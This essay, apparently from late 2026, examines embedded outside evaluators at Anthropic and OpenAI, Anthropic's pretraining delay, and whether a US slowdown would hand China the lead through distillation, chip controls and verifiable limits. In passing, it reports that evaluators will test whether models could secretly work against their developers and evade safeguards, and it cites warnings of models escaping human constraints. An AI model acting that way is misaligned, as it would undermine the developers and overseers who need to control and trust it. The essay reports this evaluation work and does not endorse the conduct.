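METR's main limit may be its size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, Anthropic's comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. One estimate put the 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter on its first day at about a tenth of the staff, which would mean roughly one METR evaluator for every 900 employees. Six people can still answer a narrow question well, such as whether a training run has started.

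OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them.

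Apollo published its terms in some detail. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks highly of all four choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. The differences are easiest to see beside METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
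| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack, and what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

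Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these conversations essential because "they help you find your blind spots", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

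Short visits have already limited what outside investigators can do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. The team had so much material to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a person's. METR's new work at OpenAI will have a narrower scope than METR proposed in October.

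### Did the delay really happen?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that it delayed anything. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see pretraining start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) covered the company's share-sale prospectus. In that filing, on 26 October, before the planned start in November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to protect its models against theft. This is almost certainly the delay Amodei described five weeks later, when he added alignment as a reason. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued, and even the sceptic at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something.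 But the filing doesn't establish the exact dates.

METR's evaluators have been inside Anthropic since October, so they should be able to check the company's plans and whether a training run has started. Anthropic could ask them to confirm publicly when pretraining begins.

The prospectus fits less well with Amodei's wider message. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will admit evaluators on its own but that any further pacing must involve the whole industry. He also finds that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The two positions are compatible if people stay involved, but the more of the loop Anthropic closes, the more progress it will give up during a waiting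 period. Still, Anthropic has gone slightly further than it told investors it would by starting the 14-day hold alone.

The hold is harder to check than the delay because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. If staff use a new model to find bugs in training code, the work may make the system more secure, more capable or both. Dropping the exemption would be worse, since it would keep the best model away from the people trying to secure it. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge doubtful cases. Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs use the model. Such a log would be easy to keep, and METR could inspect it without revealing any research.

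Critics also note that the products arrived on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But starting a pretraining run in January instead of November can only delay later models. Tech Trenches makes a better comparison with Mythos, which by Amodei's account Anthropic held back from February to June. The six-week pretraining delay may set back the company's research more than that four-month delay did, because Anthropic's staff could use Mythos while it was held back but cannot use a model that does not exist yet.

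Six weeks looks small beside Anthropic's other plans. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its team designing its own chips. Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists are accurate, since a lab can make real sacrifices while building the means to go much faster.

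The last complaint is that the essay came only eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. That is weak evidence of a plan, because Anthropic had so many of both. More than half the days from June to November fell within two weeks of just six events: its two share-sale filings, its listing, and the launches of Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. An essay published on a random day in that period would probably have looked suspicious too.

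Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. But the rise doesn't show that they approved of it. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

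## Would a US slowdown hand the lead to China?

Anthropic's delay and the waiting periods Amodei wants Congress to impose hold back only American labs. The usual objection in Washington is that Chinese labs would carry on and overtake them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

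### If Chinese labs keep going

Amodei accepts much of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". For example, if Chinese labs are seven months behind and keep their present speed, American labs that dropped to half speed would lose six months of progress a year and their whole lead in 14 months.

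If US labs lost the lead, they might never win it back. If AI does more of the research, whoever has the best models can use them to pull further ahead. The most capable systems would then belong to labs under an authoritarian government that had never agreed to slow down, and the United States would have given up its position without making the world safer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying that the US lead is only six to nine months, so "every month counts". But as a White House adviser, Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about such a short lead.

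The 14-month calculation assumes that Chinese labs would go just as fast if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this assumption matters more than today's gap. They separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those labs derive from the United States.

### How far behind China is

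In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American work so closely.

The first figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Other estimates vary with the tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Release dates probably understate the gap too, because American labs often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American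 lead to account for this.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by training on American models' outputs. ChinaTalk suspects they make up slightly more time than that by following the American labs, because they also learn in other ways.

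A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each one is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like two doublings, or having four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours makes.

On these estimates, the objection's timeline is too short. If Chinese labs relied only on their own work, they would start about 13.5 months behind, and American labs at half speed would stay ahead for 27 months instead of 14. The real figure would fall between the two, because Chinese labs would keep what they have already learned. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and this lead might be just long enough to gain one year, but not two.

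### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to avoid the wind. The best-known form is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

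Distillation lets a follower skip the most expensive part of the work. American labs now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods. A follower can collect the successful solutions without running the failed attempts. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba gathered about 151 million of these, concentrating on software engineering and long tasks, the skills most useful for automating AI research.

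Other forms of drafting need no access to the leader's model:

- Published methods, and ideas that spread through blog posts and conversation, tell a follower which experiments are worth running.
- American labs pay for failed attempts to use chips more efficiently, and followers can adopt what worked.
- Specialised datasets and training environments often become far cheaper a few months after the leading labs first buy them.
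- Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer add that Chinese developers also use American models as tools in their own work.

People disagree about how much all this matters. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, says the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the model's architecture. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford rejects the idea that distillation alone made Chinese models excellent and says "there is real innovation going on".

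Two recent cases suggest that distillation matters a good deal. In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff not to distil other companies' models, because imitation would never let them overtake the leader. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, a source told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both companies also faced chip shortages, so neither case isolates the effect of distillation.

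### Limits on computing power or methods

ChinaTalk's first scenario is a limit on what labs may use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. It concludes that this would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. The value of 3.25 months per doubling shows why. The last column assumes that drafting always recovers half the gap:

| Computing power US labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without drafting | Lead with drafting |
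|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | 1 to 1 | None | None |

The lead would shrink to these levels gradually and then stay there if computing power kept growing equally fast in both countries. A law that froze American computing power while China's grew would be much more dangerous, because the lead would keep shrinking.

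The US would keep most of its lead under this limit, but only because the limit would barely slow American labs. Giving up half their computing power would set them back by only about three months. To slow down by a full year, they would have to give up about 92% of it, which would leave them barely ahead of China.

Restricting AI's help with research would slow US labs more. METR's rough figures imply that Anthropic would work at about 60% of its present speed without that help, losing almost five months of progress each year. Chinese labs would lose some speed too, because they would have less American progress to copy, but they could keep using AI in their own research.

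Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the lead in models is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's total AI computing power. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders against each Chinese attacker. RAND, in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), also expected the American advantage in total computing power to outlast a lead in models. That advantage is reassuring about economic and military strength, but less so about a single dangerous model, which could do great harm without a computing advantage behind it.

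### Longer holds before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and now releases it in March. A law then adds six months to the wait:

| | Present wait | Longer wait, Chinese labs manage without the model | Longer wait, Chinese labs need the model |
|---|---|---|---|
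| American release | March | September | September |
| Chinese labs match it | October | October | April of the next year |
| Lead from release | 7 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| Lead from completion | 9 months | 9 months | 15 months |

The lead never shrinks when measured from the model's completion, and it grows if Chinese labs need the model to copy. ChinaTalk expects a result between those in the two right-hand columns. It also expects American labs to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

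The middle column is still a problem for everyone outside the lab, because American businesses, and government agencies without early access, would be only a month ahead of Chinese users. A longer wait also gives spies more time to steal a model that nobody can obtain legally. The table does not apply to Amodei's waiting period, which limits research and so belongs with the first scenario.

### What could reverse the result

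These results depend heavily on the 16-to-1 ratio. Parrack compares one leading American lab with one Chinese lab and finds an advantage of only about 3.5 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, that advantage is worth about six months. This is nearly the whole gap that Epoch AI observes, so drafting would explain very little of it. Chinese labs would then barely slow down if American labs did, and the original objection would be close to right. Nobody has settled which ratio matters more. Labs can't fully pool their chips with competitors, but they do learn from each other's experiments.

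American labs may also block distillation themselves. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers can still see which files Claude edits and which commands it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden, and resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts. If the defences hold, the lead should grow toward 13 months, which would give American labs more room to slow down. But Chinese labs would then be advancing on their own, which removes one reason to expect them to slow down too, and each month of a US slowdown would shorten the lead by a full month.

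CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can compete with fewer chips than the United States because it needs only enough for one very large training run. The paper judged that China had enough to match the leading American runs of the time. A government that concentrated its chips in one project could therefore do better than the national totals suggest. The paper predicts that competing this way will become much harder by 2030, when a single run may take millions of chips.

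Those who expect China to catch up can also point to a narrowing gap. For most of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the frontier. By July 2026, it estimated that the Chinese ones were only four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years.

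Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found open models trailing closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Mozilla also found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But in November METR put the doubling time for public models at 3.6 months, slightly shorter than Mozilla's figure for open ones, and if those two rates held, open models would never catch up.

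Other autumn evidence points to a wider gap. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which said the lag could reach nine months. Chinese executives have been less confident than many Americans. In a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder said only a shortage of computing power was keeping Chinese labs from catching up, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026).

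Qian doubts that better estimates of the US lead would settle the argument. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always needs a larger lead before it can slow down, the objection about China rules out a slowdown however large the lead is. Qian also examines the advantages that supposedly let China catch up regardless. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

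### Chips, stolen weights and open models

The United States can widen its lead over China, which would give its labs more room to slow down without losing it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Some operators that already rent out such chips must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

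The effect on China as a whole may be smaller. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. On the scale used above, losing all the rented chips would set Chinese labs back by about 1.3 months on average, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the delay to nearly three months. Labs such as Moonshot, which train mostly abroad, would lose far more, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles.

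Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap left by US export controls. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 production will equal only 1–2% of American AI computing capacity. But the controls give Chinese labs more reason to buy from Huawei. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends the old policy of letting those labs rent chips abroad, partly because it drew business away from Chinese chipmakers. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American industry needs.

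None of these measures protects the American lead from theft. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy weights or research secrets overnight, and says the labs are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing them. A thief who took a finished model's weights would have the model immediately, but not the chips to run it widely or the experience to build the next one. That is roughly why, in the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals both secrets and weights but remains three to six months behind. Slowing down could even help protect the lead if labs used the time to secure their systems, as Anthropic says it is doing.

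Open-weight Chinese models make a US lead less useful for safety. Most leading Chinese labs publish their best models, so anyone can download a model about as capable as the best American ones were some months earlier, and remove its safeguards. A US slowdown would not withdraw the models already released, and it would delay the next ones only to the extent that Chinese labs rely on American work. American labs can use a slowdown to study how their own models might escape control, but it gives the world much less protection against people who misuse Chinese ones. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*).

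### Beijing's answer

China could also agree to slow down, but its first public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Sputnik's version of the story, *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), quotes one of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, as saying of the labs, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

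Amodei's essay proposed an agreement with authoritarian governments, and it also asked for tighter chip controls and for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* noted. His reasoning is consistent, since a larger lead lets democracies slow down without China's consent. But to a Chinese official, the offer amounts to accepting second place in return for safety. The United States would probably have to offer something more, such as access to some chips, and any such concession would shorten the lead.

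When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump nevertheless agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei welcomed in his November essay. According to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*, the two governments had still not defined an AI incident or decided which ones to report. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for reporting. A government could use the hotline to warn the other side about such an event or to explain that runaway agents were not a deliberate attack, but the hotline does nothing to limit the pace of AI development.

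Warnings about AI in official Chinese writing have also become stronger. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not set policy, and the experts who spoke at a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards still opposed a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that development comes first, but he would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted compulsory incident reporting like that in civil aviation.

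That leaves some room for a narrow agreement on self-improving systems. China may also be less interested in racing to build them than Americans assume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through industry and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, Beijing would give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced systems than on AI in general.

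### What each side could check

Large computing clusters are the easiest thing to verify because they need many advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers, and their buildings, cooling and power supply are hard to hide. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to Mint. The technology is meant to stop smuggling, but it could also help inspectors confirm how many chips a declared site holds. It would not cover Huawei's chips, so China would have to accept something similar for its own.

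Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. An agreement that covered only pretraining would miss most of the training. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. During reinforcement learning, much of a cluster generates answers, as it does when serving customers. Telling reinforcement learning apart from customer use would probably require access to the software or to records kept on the chips, and both governments would worry that this access could be used for espionage.

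A limit on total computing power avoids that problem, and it can still work despite some cheating. At 3.25 months per doubling, a country that secretly ran a quarter more chips than allowed would gain only about a month. Inspectors would mainly need to catch large violations, which are the easiest to find.

Inspectors could not count better algorithms. A team can develop one on a modest number of chips, store it in a few files and run it on a cluster that inspectors have already approved. An improvement that made training ten times as efficient would be worth nearly 11 months of progress, far more than the hidden chips. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, as in the earlier overhang example, both countries would also keep advancing at about a quarter of their former speed under a fixed limit. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, and each side would have to trust that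 the other had not made a secret breakthrough.

The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Inspectors could test these methods at a few declared data centres before either government accepts any limit.
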